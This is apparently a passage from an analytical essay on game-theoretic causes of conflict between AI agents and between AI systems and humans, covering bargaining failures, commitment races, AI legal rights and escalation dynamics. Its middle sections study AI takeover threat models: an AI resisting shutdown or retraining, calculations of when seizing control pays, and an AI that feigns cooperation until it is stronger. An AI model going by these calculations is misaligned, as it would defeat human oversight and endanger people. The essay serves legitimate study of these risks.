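Fearon's own version has no last year, and each period counts for δ times as much as the one before, where δ is below 1. B attacks if δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ is greater than *b*(1 − δ)², where *p*₁ is A's chance of winning now and *p*₂ is its chance from the next period on. With δ at 0.9 and the war cost *b* at 0.1, a rise from 0.30 to 0.34 is enough to make B attack. B's loss would be permanent, but A can compensate B in advance with at most one period's use of the strip. If the same rise came in two steps of 0.02, A could compensate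 B at each step and avoid war. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts of power underlie commitment problems in general. An army usually takes years to grow, whereas a software update might reach every guard overnight, so power could shift faster between machines.

An advantage in striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does, and both know this. A will attack unless it gets at least 0.7, and B will attack unless it gets at least 0.5. These are the same demands as in the example with secrets, though neither side is mistaken. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often so large, because European states already had the weapons of 1914 before that summer and had stayed at peace. He thinks it more often narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept and makes other problems harder to solve. He also finds it far-fetched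 that two states in an assurance game would fail to talk their way to peace if coordination were their only problem. But in the models where fear spreads, coordination isn't the only problem, because neither side knows what the other wants.

Settlement is harder when a concession would shift the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded small islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Two software agents that share a computer could face the same difficulty if one demanded administrator access. Granting it might end the dispute but leave the other agent helpless in the next one.

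### What agents could do if they read each other's code

Unlike a general, a program might be able to prove what it knows and bind its successor, because another program can read its code. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes an extreme case that Moshe Tennenholtz worked out in 2004. Two owners face a prisoner's dilemma, and each submits a program to play for them. Each program can read the other's code before it moves. If both owners submit a program that holds fire when the other's code is identical to its own and attacks otherwise, neither program attacks.

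With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, both owners get 3. If either owner submits a different program, the other's program attacks, and the owner who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so mutual peace is an equilibrium even though the game is played once and no court enforces the peace. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz's program would attack if the other side's code contained even an extra space. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a version that responds to the other program's behaviour instead of its text. With a small probability it holds fire unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulated program holds fire unconditionally. Every program above it in the chain of simulations then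 holds fire too. If the small probability is 5 per cent, a program that always attacks gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 1.2, compared with the 3 it would have got by holding fire.

These programs deal with broken promises, but a party that could prove its strength may still prefer to keep it secret. Often, being able to prove strength is enough to make parties reveal it. The strongest party shows its strength, observers start to read silence as weakness, and the next strongest then has to do the same, until only the weakest has anything left to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which this does not happen. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of some territory without knowing whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would not launch a sneak attack on a guess, because it would lose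 more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. But inspectors who came to assess the army would also learn where the weak point was, so a strong country 2 keeps them out. If strong armies are rare enough, country 1 assumes it is facing a weak one and offers too little, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is to make disclosure conditional. Country 2 reveals everything, but only to an opponent that has already committed to a particular division and to not exploiting the weak point. Anyone who refuses these terms learns nothing and faces punishment. They prove that with such devices any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium, so long as it gives each party at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. That includes efficient outcomes, where no alternative would be better for everyone. They also wrote a program that carries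 out this strategy without having to recognise an exact copy of itself. If the program cooperates unconditionally 1 per cent of the time, a cheat can exploit it to gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

Under one proposal for keeping the secrets safe, each agent would put a copy of itself in a sealed box. The copies would inspect each other's full code and report only what the agreed terms allowed. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would erase its contents.

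Agents with these abilities could settle the disputes in the earlier examples. The pair with estimates of 0.8 and 0.4 could have their copies share information and report a common estimate. The agent whose new guards arrive next year could build a successor system whose goal is to carry out the treaty, an arrangement AI researchers call a "value handshake". The agents could also replace war with a lottery or a simulated war that gives each the same chance of winning as a real one. They would have to bind themselves in advance to accept the result, which they would be able to do.

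But the theorem shows only that a peaceful equilibrium exists. Two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton call their framework an idealised standard and say that neither present AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency it needs. An agent would have to prove that the code it had shared was the code it was running. A neural network's commitments may be hidden among its parameters, where another developer's agent could not find them. DiGiovanni and Clifton also cite a 2017 experiment in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning to negotiate reached agreement with humans less often than one trained to imitate people. That agent was far weaker than today's, but it had learned to bargain hard, which is a different skill from reaching agreement.

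### Why capability may not be enough

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) consider whether future AI systems would solve these problems without help. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can. Their series is from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London. In the part on causes, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton accepts that AGIs may be much better than people at proving what they know and binding themselves to commitments, but he gives three reasons why they might still fight over secrets or broken promises.

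Time pressure could prevent a settlement. If building a more transparent successor is slow and difficult, an agent that stops to do it may fall behind a rival that does not. Early systems could also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or redesign themselves, and until they can, they may be little better than humans at avoiding war. Lastly, some facts may be too complicated to disclose. If the only way to learn how hard a large and complex system would fight is to run resource-intensive simulations of it, a summary will not be enough, and the other side may be unable to check that the disclosure is honest.

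All three are reasons to expect trouble early on, or between very complex systems. They apply less strongly to mature agents of moderate complexity that have time to prepare. For those agents, the optimists' case on secrets and promises seems good to me only in the sense that no known result rules it out.

Other causes of conflict would remain even if both sides were perfectly honest and kept every promise. One is a taste for conflict. Suppose A values each unit that B loses as highly as a unit it gains itself, and B does the same with A's losses. In the first example, each side's losses from war are then offset by its satisfaction at the other's losses, and the range from 0.5 to 0.7 shrinks to the single split of 0.6. Clifton thinks agents that see no net loss in conflict are unlikely, but milder spite or a liking for risk also narrows the range and so makes every other cause more dangerous.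 Training could produce such preferences by accident. If developers keep whichever agents score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by harming an opponent more than it harms itself.

Partial progress could make things worse. An agent whose threats become somewhat more believable may make more of them, and some will fail and have to be carried out.

### Commitment races

Agents that can make binding promises can also make binding demands. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents which choose purely by expected consequences will want to bind themselves as early as possible. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat because giving in has better consequences, and it makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in. In the game of chicken, for example, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other driver then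 does better by swerving.

The strip of land example can also illustrate a race of this kind. A's chance of winning is again 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If both agents stay flexible, they settle on 0.6 for A. But A could bind itself to fight unless it gets 0.68, and B could bind itself to fight unless it gets 0.48. A flexible opponent would accept either demand.

| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
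|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| A binds itself | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.50, 0.30 |

This is a game of chicken. If A knows that B has bound itself, A does better by giving way and taking 0.52. If each must choose without knowing whether the other has bound itself, each does better by binding itself as long as the chance that the other binds is below 80 per cent. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each binds itself with probability 0.8, and they go to war 64 per cent of the time. This happens even though neither side has secrets about strength or cost and every promise is perfectly reliable. Without the power to bind themselves, they would have split the strip peacefully.

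A more destructive war need not deter the agents from committing. If each side would lose 0.3 in a war, the bargaining range stretches from 0.3 to 0.9, and each agent has more to gain by committing. With demands equally close to the ends of the wider range, each agent commits with probability 0.93, and war follows 87 per cent of the time.

In a commitment race, which agent is first depends on what each knew when it committed, not on when it committed. An agent that learns of its rival's commitment before making its own yields, so it has a reason to commit before finding out what its rival has done. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. They define a fair division slightly differently, and each counts any demand for more than its own definition allows as bullying. When they meet many years later, they are locked into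 all-out war.

Kokotajlo argues that even agents clever enough to rewrite themselves may not foresee this problem in time, because the pressure is to commit early, when they know less than they will later. He says ruinous threats are fairly rare among people because people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas a program may need only a change to its code. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one, and he describes his claims as strong but weakly held. The example of the two AGIs also requires both to make commitments with no exceptions, which would be strange for a careful agent.

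A careful agent could add an exception to its commitment, such as "if you have bound yourself too, and your commitment has this same clause, we draw lots at odds of 0.6 to 0.4". If both agents bind themselves with this clause, they get 0.6 and 0.4 on average instead of a war. If only one includes it, that agent is no worse off than without it. Clifton suggests a hierarchy of such fallbacks, each taking effect when the commitments below it conflict. He also mentions "surrogate goals", which would make an agent respond to a threat of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against what its owners care about. If someone then carried out a threat, it would do little damage.

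The fallback works only if both agents adopt it and accept the same odds. Two designers who disagree about a fair split of the land may also disagree about a fair lottery for it.

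## The view that humans and AI systems would attack each other first

Two programs might keep the peace by reading each other's code, but a human government has no code to read. An AI system could predict whether people would keep a promise only from their laws, their record and what they would gain by breaking it. People could inspect the AI system, but they would have trouble understanding what they found. Some writers conclude that each side would have good reason to strike first.

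Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, give the most detailed version of the argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). It concerns misaligned AGI, meaning AGI with goals that its makers did not want it to have. They restrict it to systems of moderate power, because people can switch off a weak system whatever its goals are, and a vastly stronger one would risk little by attacking them. In the wide range between, either side might win or lose everything.

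### Why attacking pays under present law

In law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it, so the company may copy, alter or delete it with the backing of the courts and police. Suppose an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent. The owner will want the replacement. Being replaced would end the AI's pursuit of its own goals, so it has reason to resist, and if it did, governments would probably take the company's side. The AI therefore has to treat far more people than the company's staff as possible enemies. The company alone benefits from switching the AI off, but everyone shares the risk that the AI will retaliate.

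Salib and Goldstein reduce this to a game between "humans" and "AIs" in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack is anything that stops the AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown and retraining, and an AI attack is anything that does the same to humans. An attacker would aim to disable the other side permanently, because a survivor could regroup and strike back. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff.

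| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

On this view, humans and AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack, and each ends up with a third of what peace would have given it. The threat of legal punishment would not deter the AI, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose.

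Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it rests on four assumptions: a successful attacker gets the resources the loser would have used, attacks destroy some of what there is to win, attacking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one attack does. Salib and Goldstein accept that the situation could instead be an assurance game or a game of chicken. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of the three to escape. That makes it a good test for a remedy, but it isn't evidence that people and AI systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

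### Why a right not to be harmed might not help

One remedy would be to give AI systems a legal right not to be deleted or reprogrammed without good cause. Owners could still make an AI work for them all day, so Salib and Goldstein rename the humans' hostile choice "exploit" and the AI's peaceful choice "obey".

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
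| AI obeys | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

The law has moved 1,500 from humans to the AI in the bottom-left cell, which is now the only equilibrium. An exploited AI gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling, while humans get 3,500 by exploiting it and 3,000 by leaving it alone. Both sides do better than they would by attacking each other. But the peace depends on humans continuing to exploit the AI, because if they left it alone, it would gain 2,000 by attacking them.

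The remedy also fails if the payoffs change a little. The AI will obey only if the law transfers more than 1,000 to it, and humans will prefer this arrangement to ignoring the AI only if they keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met only if the prize for a one-sided attack is above 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that with a prize of 3,999, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer is both large enough for the AI and small enough for humans.

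Even where a suitable transfer exists, the AI has to believe that it will last. Humans lose whatever the AI gains from the right, so they would always be tempted to take the right back. An AI that expected them to do so would have the same reason to attack as in the original game.

### How trade could change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Companies, which aren't human either, already have these rights. The proposal depends only on whether an AI responds to incentives, not on whether it is conscious or can suffer.

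A treaty in which both sides promised not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary trade instead. An AI needs computing power, which humans own, and it might earn some by designing a vaccine. Without a court, whoever received their half first would do best to keep it and give nothing back, so neither side would trade. With a court that penalizes cheating, both gain by keeping the bargain. In their example, each side gains 3 from a trade. Either side could seize 5,000 by attacking, but that would end the game. Trade can continue, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than it could have seized.

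The AI also needs property rights, so that people can't confiscate what it earns, and the right to sue, so that they can't get better terms by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portugal, where the Inquisition seized its victims' assets and particularly targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant because they could not recover a loan from someone the Inquisition had jailed.

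The calculation of 1,667 trades leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed, which is too optimistic. If each trade counts for *g* times as much as the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − *g*), which is more than 5,000 only if *g* is above 0.9994. If *g* is 0.99, the whole series is worth 300, so no number of trades would reach 5,000.

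Frequent trade makes this condition easier to meet. If the two sides trade every day, a *g* of 0.9994 means valuing a gain a year from now at about 80 per cent of the same gain today, which does not require unusual patience. But the risk that trade will stop has the same effect as impatience. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance each day that humans would permanently cancel the AI's rights, even a perfectly patient AI could expect only about 3,000 from trade, and would do better to attack.

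If trade is worth more than 5,000 to each side, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, and a side that tries to trade with an attacker gets nothing. If trade is worth 5,001, each side must be 99.9 per cent sure that the other will not attack for trading to be the better choice. If it is worth 10,000, a one in six chance that the other will not attack is enough. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains to be very large, so they think both sides would settle on trade. They also think granting the rights would help by showing the AI what humans intend.

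Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review of research on trade between countries found about twice as many studies that linked trade with peace as studies that found the opposite. But in all these cases both sides were human, and neither could expect to stop needing the other's work.

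An AI might come to do every job better than people do, but Salib and Goldstein argue that it could still gain from hiring them. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in billing to do it, so she saves money by paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could spend all its computing power on primes.

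This works if the AI is short of computer chips, because people can live without them. If the AI were short of energy, people would be using up what it needed most. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

### Why a settlement would be hard to reach

People and AI systems might also avoid a fight by dividing what they both want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model and still finds a significant risk of war. He thinks Fearon's two main obstacles to a bargain, private information and unreliable promises, would be especially serious between humans and AI.

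It would be hard to estimate who would win a war between humans and AI systems. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test is little help in predicting the outcome of a war, and there have been no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Biological weapons might not harm a machine. Goldstein recognises that both sides might find the question equally hard and still agree on an answer. But he expects them to disagree, because an AI may make predictions by very different methods and because many people may assume that machines will always obey.

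Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything in dispute. If humans are certain they will win, they will accept no less than 80 per cent of the total. An AI that puts its own chance of winning above 25 per cent expects more than 20 per cent from a war, so no division satisfies both.

The other obstacle is the commitment problem that a rising power creates, since AI systems are likely to become stronger. Developers can improve them with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly help improve their successors. As in Fearon's model, sudden jumps are more dangerous than gradual growth.

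Humans and AI systems would probably bargain over an off switch and the AI's freedom to improve itself, and both would also change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off switch in return for computing time would give up its means of enforcing the deal. Finland refused to give up its islands in 1939 for a similar reason.

Goldstein also considers whether a war could stay limited once it began. He models this as another assurance game. Each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to show restraint too.

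Human enemies have often relied on obvious limits that each expects the other to observe, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas. Schelling called these focal points. They work best when both sides have something similar to lose. AI systems, however, may have no civilians of their own to protect by sparing human ones, and their data centres may be in the middle of human cities.

All this assumes that AI systems could fight as an organised party. Goldstein imagines them first going on strike against the companies that use their labour, then pooling money and defending each other. They could fight a civil war inside a weak state without having a state of their own. A single powerful system, or many copies of one, could also fight without political organisation.

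Goldstein's proposed remedies include better tests of what AI systems can do, limits on how fast they improve, and design choices that make them reason more like people. He also suggests giving them territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war would have a natural boundary. But a territory would also give them a base from which to organise a war, which conflicts with his suggestion to make it harder for AI systems to act together.

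### When fighting would pay for the AI

Neither paper calculates how likely shutdown would have to seem to an AI before it fought back. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026), a single-author preprint, offers a simple model that can be used to calculate this. An AI earns a reward *r* in each time step that it keeps running. Humans shut it down with probability *p* in each step, after which it earns nothing. The AI can accept this risk, or it can take control, which removes the risk for good but brings a one-off loss *C*. Later rewards are discounted by *g* per step, as before.

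If the AI stays under human control, each step's expected reward is *g*(1 − *p*) times that of the step before, because the AI discounts future rewards and may not survive to receive them. The total over all steps is *r*/(1 − *g*(1 − *p*)). If it fights, it loses *C* and earns nothing in the first step, then earns *r* in every later step, for a total of −*C* + *gr*/(1 − *g*).

With *r* = 1, *g* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, staying is worth 50.25 and fighting is worth 99 − *C*. The AI should fight if *C*, the reward it loses by fighting, is less than 48.75, or nearly 49 steps' worth. A 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step about halves the value of staying.

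If humans never shut the AI down, staying is worth 100 to it and fighting is worth at most 99, so the AI never gains by fighting. Its only motive for fighting in this model is therefore self-defence.

Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, an AI facing a 1 per cent risk needs a chance of success above 51 per cent, even when fighting causes no losses. The table extends the calculation to other levels of risk, still with *r* = 1 and *g* = 0.99.

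| Shutdown chance per step | Value of staying | Highest cost worth paying for certain success | Success chance needed if fighting is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | fighting never pays | fighting never pays |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 | 92% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 48.7 | 51% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 | 9% |

An AI that expects to be shut down within about ten steps would attempt a takeover with a one in ten chance of success, while one that people rarely shut down would need to be almost sure of winning. The AI might also value what its replacement would achieve. If that is 80 per cent of what the AI wants, not attempting a takeover is worth about 90 even at a shutdown risk of 1 per cent, and the success chance it needs rises from 51 to 91 per cent.

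Saklakov also states that misaligned agents with almost any goal would eventually confront humans, citing a theorem by Turner and colleagues about agents that avoid shutdown. His formulas support a weaker claim. An agent whose *g* is 0.5 would never fight, even if fighting carried no penalty and it faced a 50 per cent chance of shutdown at every step, because it gives too little weight to the future.

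A further assumption is that waiting does not help the AI, so it fights either at once or never. That would be wrong for an AI that is growing stronger. Suppose its chance of a successful takeover is 30 per cent now and will be 90 per cent in 20 steps, with a shutdown risk of 1 per cent and no losses from the fighting itself. Attacking now is worth about 30, cooperating for ever about 50, and cooperating for 20 steps and then attacking about 76. Until it attacked, its behaviour would look the same as that of an AI that meant to cooperate for good. People who suspected this would have a reason to shut it down early, which is the preventive motive Goldstein describes.

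### Is it a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

In Salib and Goldstein's table, an AI gains 2,000 by attacking people who would have left it alone, so it has a reason to attack besides protecting itself. In Saklakov's model, an AI loses at least 1 by doing so, which leaves self-protection as its only reason to attack.

Saklakov also models the humans' choice between trusting the AI and shutting it down pre-emptively. He concludes that peace cannot be an equilibrium if the AI does at least as well by fighting as by staying. But he holds the chance of shutdown fixed when he calculates the AI's gain, so even humans who trust the AI switch it off 1 per cent of the time. If trusting humans never switch it off, the AI always does better by cooperating, and mutual peace is an equilibrium. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium as long as an AI under attack does better by fighting than by submitting,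 so his own formulas describe an assurance game.

That result depends on a takeover bringing the AI nothing except safety. If control of more computers raised its reward from 1 to 1.5 per step, a successful takeover would be worth 148.5 − *C*. The AI would then attack even people who would never shut it down, provided *C* was less than 48.5. Salib and Goldstein's payoffs include such a gain, which seems more realistic for an AI whose goals need ever more computing power, such as finding prime numbers. An AI with a limited task that it could already carry out would be closer to Saklakov's case.

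In an assurance game, a believable promise not to shut the AI down would be enough to keep the peace. With *g* at 0.99, the chance of shutdown would only have to be below about 1 in 10,000 per step, because fighting would then not leave the AI better off, even if it were certain to win without losses. Companies would find this hard to promise, because they routinely replace old software and want an off switch in case an AI turns out to be dangerous. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise would not help, because the AI would attack even if it believed the promise. People would instead have to make peace more beneficial to the AI or attacking less so.

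### Would rights make AI systems more dangerous?

The obvious objection to the rights proposal is that an AI with money could buy computing power, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that being able to win does not by itself give an AI a reason to fight, and that it would attack only if it expected to gain more from winning than from continued trade. They would also deny AI systems any right to copy or improve themselves without limit, or to keep their abilities secret. They add that fines could deter an AI that has property to lose.

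The reply is sound, but it does not show that humans would keep their share of resources. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40 per cent from war, so any deal must leave humans with between 40 and 60 per cent. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95 per cent, the human share in any deal falls to between 4 and 24 per cent. Peace would still be possible, but rights that made the AI stronger would make the terms of peace much worse for people.

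Another objection is that humans could take the rights away. Salib and Goldstein think humans would be less likely to take away these rights than a bare right not to be harmed, because they would lose the profits of trade. They point out that the United States enforces the contracts of foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote, and that few governments tax such groups so heavily that their rights become worthless.

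But "humans" would not decide as a single player. A company that seized its AI's bank account would keep the money, while everyone who traded with AI systems would share the damage to trust. Salib and Goldstein make the same point about shutting an AI down. They expect courts to restrain individual companies, which might work as long as legislators did not change the law.

The promise would be weakest if humans expected AI systems to stop needing them. Suppose 1,000 profitable trades remain before that happens. Humans can expect a total payoff of 3,000 from trading, after which the AI systems might attack, but they could get 5,000 by attacking first. An AI that foresaw this would have reason to attack even earlier. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation is an equilibrium in their model only if trade has no known end.

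This conflict could be avoided if developers built AI systems that share human goals. Salib and Goldstein accept that it might be wise to ban AGI until then if a ban were feasible, but they doubt that it is. They propose AI rights as a remedy if misaligned systems appear anyway. They think this is likely because developers have no reliable way to give an AI the goals they intend, and because in tests some models have resisted attempts to change their goals, though the meaning of these results is disputed.

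Saklakov proves that a well-aligned AI would never confront humans, but he does so by defining alignment as an extremely large penalty for fighting. The theorem does not show how to build such a system, and he warns that checking whether a system meets this definition may be too complex in practice. He therefore fears that people might attack an aligned AI by mistake. That would be less disastrous than the war his model describes, because the AI would let them switch it off without a fight, though they would lose its help.

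## The view that automatic responses escalate without anyone intending it

In the arguments so far, an agent attacks because it expects to do better by attacking than by waiting. Other writers think motives matter less than the rules each side uses to respond to the other. Two defensive rules can each be sensible and still escalate a conflict when they interact, even if neither machine's owner is afraid, greedy or aware of what is happening.

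Two booksellers produced a harmless example in 2011. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Michael Eisen (2011), describes what a researcher in his laboratory found when looking on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each, and their prices kept rising. Eisen worked out the sellers' rules by watching the page. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

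Each rule made business sense. Profnath wanted to undercut other new copies slightly. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and would have to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it had to charge more than profnath. But 0.9983 times 1.270589 is about 1.27, so each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed, falling to $134.97. At one round a day, a price of $134.97 would take about 51 days to climb back to the peak.

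Bordeebook's mark-up alone could not have made the prices rise. If profnath had undercut Bordeebook by more than 21 per cent, prices would have fallen even with the same mark-up.

### When an exchange of fire dies out

The same arithmetic applies to the border guards. Suppose the northern guard fires by mistake with a force of 10, in invented units, and each guard then answers with a fixed multiple of the force it received. If the multiple is 0.8, the replies shrink to 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on, and the total force, including the first shot, approaches 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50. If the multiple is 1.2, the replies grow to 12, 14.4, 17.28, and the twentieth is about 383.

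The guards need not have the same multiple. What matters is the product of the two.

| North's multiple | South's multiple | Product | Result of a first shot of 10 by the north |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | dies out at a total of 50 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | dies out at a total of 450 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | grows slowly; twentieth reply about 22 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | grows fast; twentieth reply about 383 |

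An engineer who tested only the northern guard could not tell which row of the table it would end up in. The guard may not look aggressive. If it is instructed to match incoming force exactly, but its sensors overestimate that force by 20 per cent, its real multiple is 1.2. If the southern guard has the same fault, each government's records will show that its own guard only matched the force used against it.

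The figures in the table are the same at any speed, but a faster exchange leaves people less time to intervene in the cases shown in the last two rows. If both guards have a multiple of 1.2 and exchange one shot a day, a government that takes three days to order a ceasefire stops the exchange at a force of about 17. At one shot a second, an operator who needs half a minute to notice the alarm and press a stop button would be too late to prevent a reply with a force of nearly 2,400.

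Unlike the book price, a real exchange of fire could not grow like this for long, because guards run out of ammunition and a destroyed guard cannot reply. Two guards firing only at each other would soon stop, so the greater danger is that their exchange triggers other weapons with larger arsenals.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and pioneer of weather forecasting, had applied similar reasoning to arms races in the first half of the twentieth century. Let *x* and *y* be the armaments of two countries. In his model they change at these rates:

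rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

rate of change of *y* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

The reaction rates *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country arms in response to the other's weapons. The restraint rates *α* and *β* measure how strongly the burden of a country's own weapons holds it back from arming further. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions that would make a country arm even if its rival had no weapons.

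Suppose the second country permanently adds one unit of arms. The first country then adds *k*/*α* units, the point at which the extra restraint balances the extra reaction. The second country responds to each of those units by adding *l*/*β* of its own, so its original unit leads it to add *kl*/*αβ* more. If that number is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and the two countries settle at a stable level. Stability therefore requires *kl*, the product of the reaction rates, to be less than *αβ*, the product of the restraint rates.

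For example, if both restraint rates are 1 and both grievances are 10, countries that do not react to each other settle at 10 units each. With reaction rates of 0.5, they settle at 20. With rates of 0.9 they settle at 100, and with rates of 1.1 they never settle. A small increase in the reaction rates can thus have little effect when they are low but a very large effect when they are close to 1.

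The grievances affect how many weapons two stable countries end up with, but they do not appear in the stability condition. This is the mathematical basis for saying that motives do not matter, but that claim is slightly too strong, because goodwill can keep an unstable pair at peace until a shock pushes their stocks above a threshold. For example, if the reaction rates are 1.1 and both countries feel goodwill, with *g* and *h* at −10, equal stocks below 100 shrink to nothing and equal stocks above 100 grow without limit.

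Richardson said that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. This is a good reason to doubt that the model describes governments, which can stop to think, but the doubt does not apply to a gun with fixed instructions. Fearon's objection that an arms race does not by itself explain a war is also weaker here. If *x* and *y* measure shells fired rather than shells stored, the escalation is itself fighting, and no government has to make a further decision to start it.

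### What mistakes do to strict retaliation

A guard that always answers one shot with one shot has a multiple of exactly 1, the boundary between an exchange that dies out and one that grows. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a computer tournament in which strategies played the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The most successful strategy was a simple one that retaliates in this way, called tit for tat. A guard using it would hold fire in the first round and then copy the other side's last move.

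The strategies in that tournament never misfired. If two tit-for-tat guards are at peace and the northern one fires by accident, the southern one fires in the next round. The northern guard holds fire in that round, because the southern one held fire in the round before, and then fires in the round after. They keep taking turns firing until one of them makes another mistake, which either restores peace or starts a period in which both fire every round. In the long run the guards spend a quarter of their time in each of the four cells of the table, so each holds fire half the time and averages 2.25 per round instead of 3.

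Making mistakes rarer does not raise this average, because it prolongs the feuds as well as the peace. If each guard errs once in 1,000 rounds, the first peace and the feud that follows it each last about 500 rounds on average. That peace would last well over a year at one round a day, but about eight minutes at one round a second.

Occasional forgiveness solves most of the problem. In 1992 the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied a version of tit for tat that sometimes holds fire after an attack. Frozen Evolution's *Generous Tit for Tat* gives its rate of forgiveness as 30 per cent, and for the payoffs used here the exact figure is one third. That is the most a guard can forgive without letting an attacker come out ahead. A machine that attacks once gets 5 instead of 3, so it gains 2. If it then holds fire while the victim retaliates, it gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round,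 so it loses 3. When the victim retaliates two times out of three, the expected loss is 2, which cancels the gain.

Each shot now draws a reply only two thirds of the time, so a mistake leads on average to two more shots before the firing stops. Two forgiving guards that each err once in 1,000 rounds hold fire about 99.7 per cent of the time. In a later tournament with random errors, tit for tat did rather badly, and strategies were quite effective if they cooperated more than their partners did.

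People have the same difficulty as the programs. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, reports experiments in which unintended errors reduced cooperation when a person's partner followed strict tit for tat. In the same experiments, a more generous partner could counteract this effect.

A guard with several neighbours may have to forgive more than a guard with one. Reiter (2018) models "crosstalk", in which what happens to a player in one game affects how it behaves in another. Crosstalk makes cooperation harder to maintain and requires more forgiveness, and tit for tat cannot sustain cooperation under it. Guards that shared one threat estimate would be vulnerable to crosstalk, because a shot on the eastern border could make the guns on the western border more likely to fire.

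All these results assume that both players survive to play the next round. Another successful strategy, called "win-stay, lose-shift," repeats its last move if that move did well and changes it otherwise. After an accidental shot, two guards using this strategy attack each other once and then both return to peace. That works in a laboratory game, but with real guns the single round of mutual attack might destroy both guards. Forgiving strategies also cannot help if the accidental shot disables the guard it hits.

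### The flash crash of 2010

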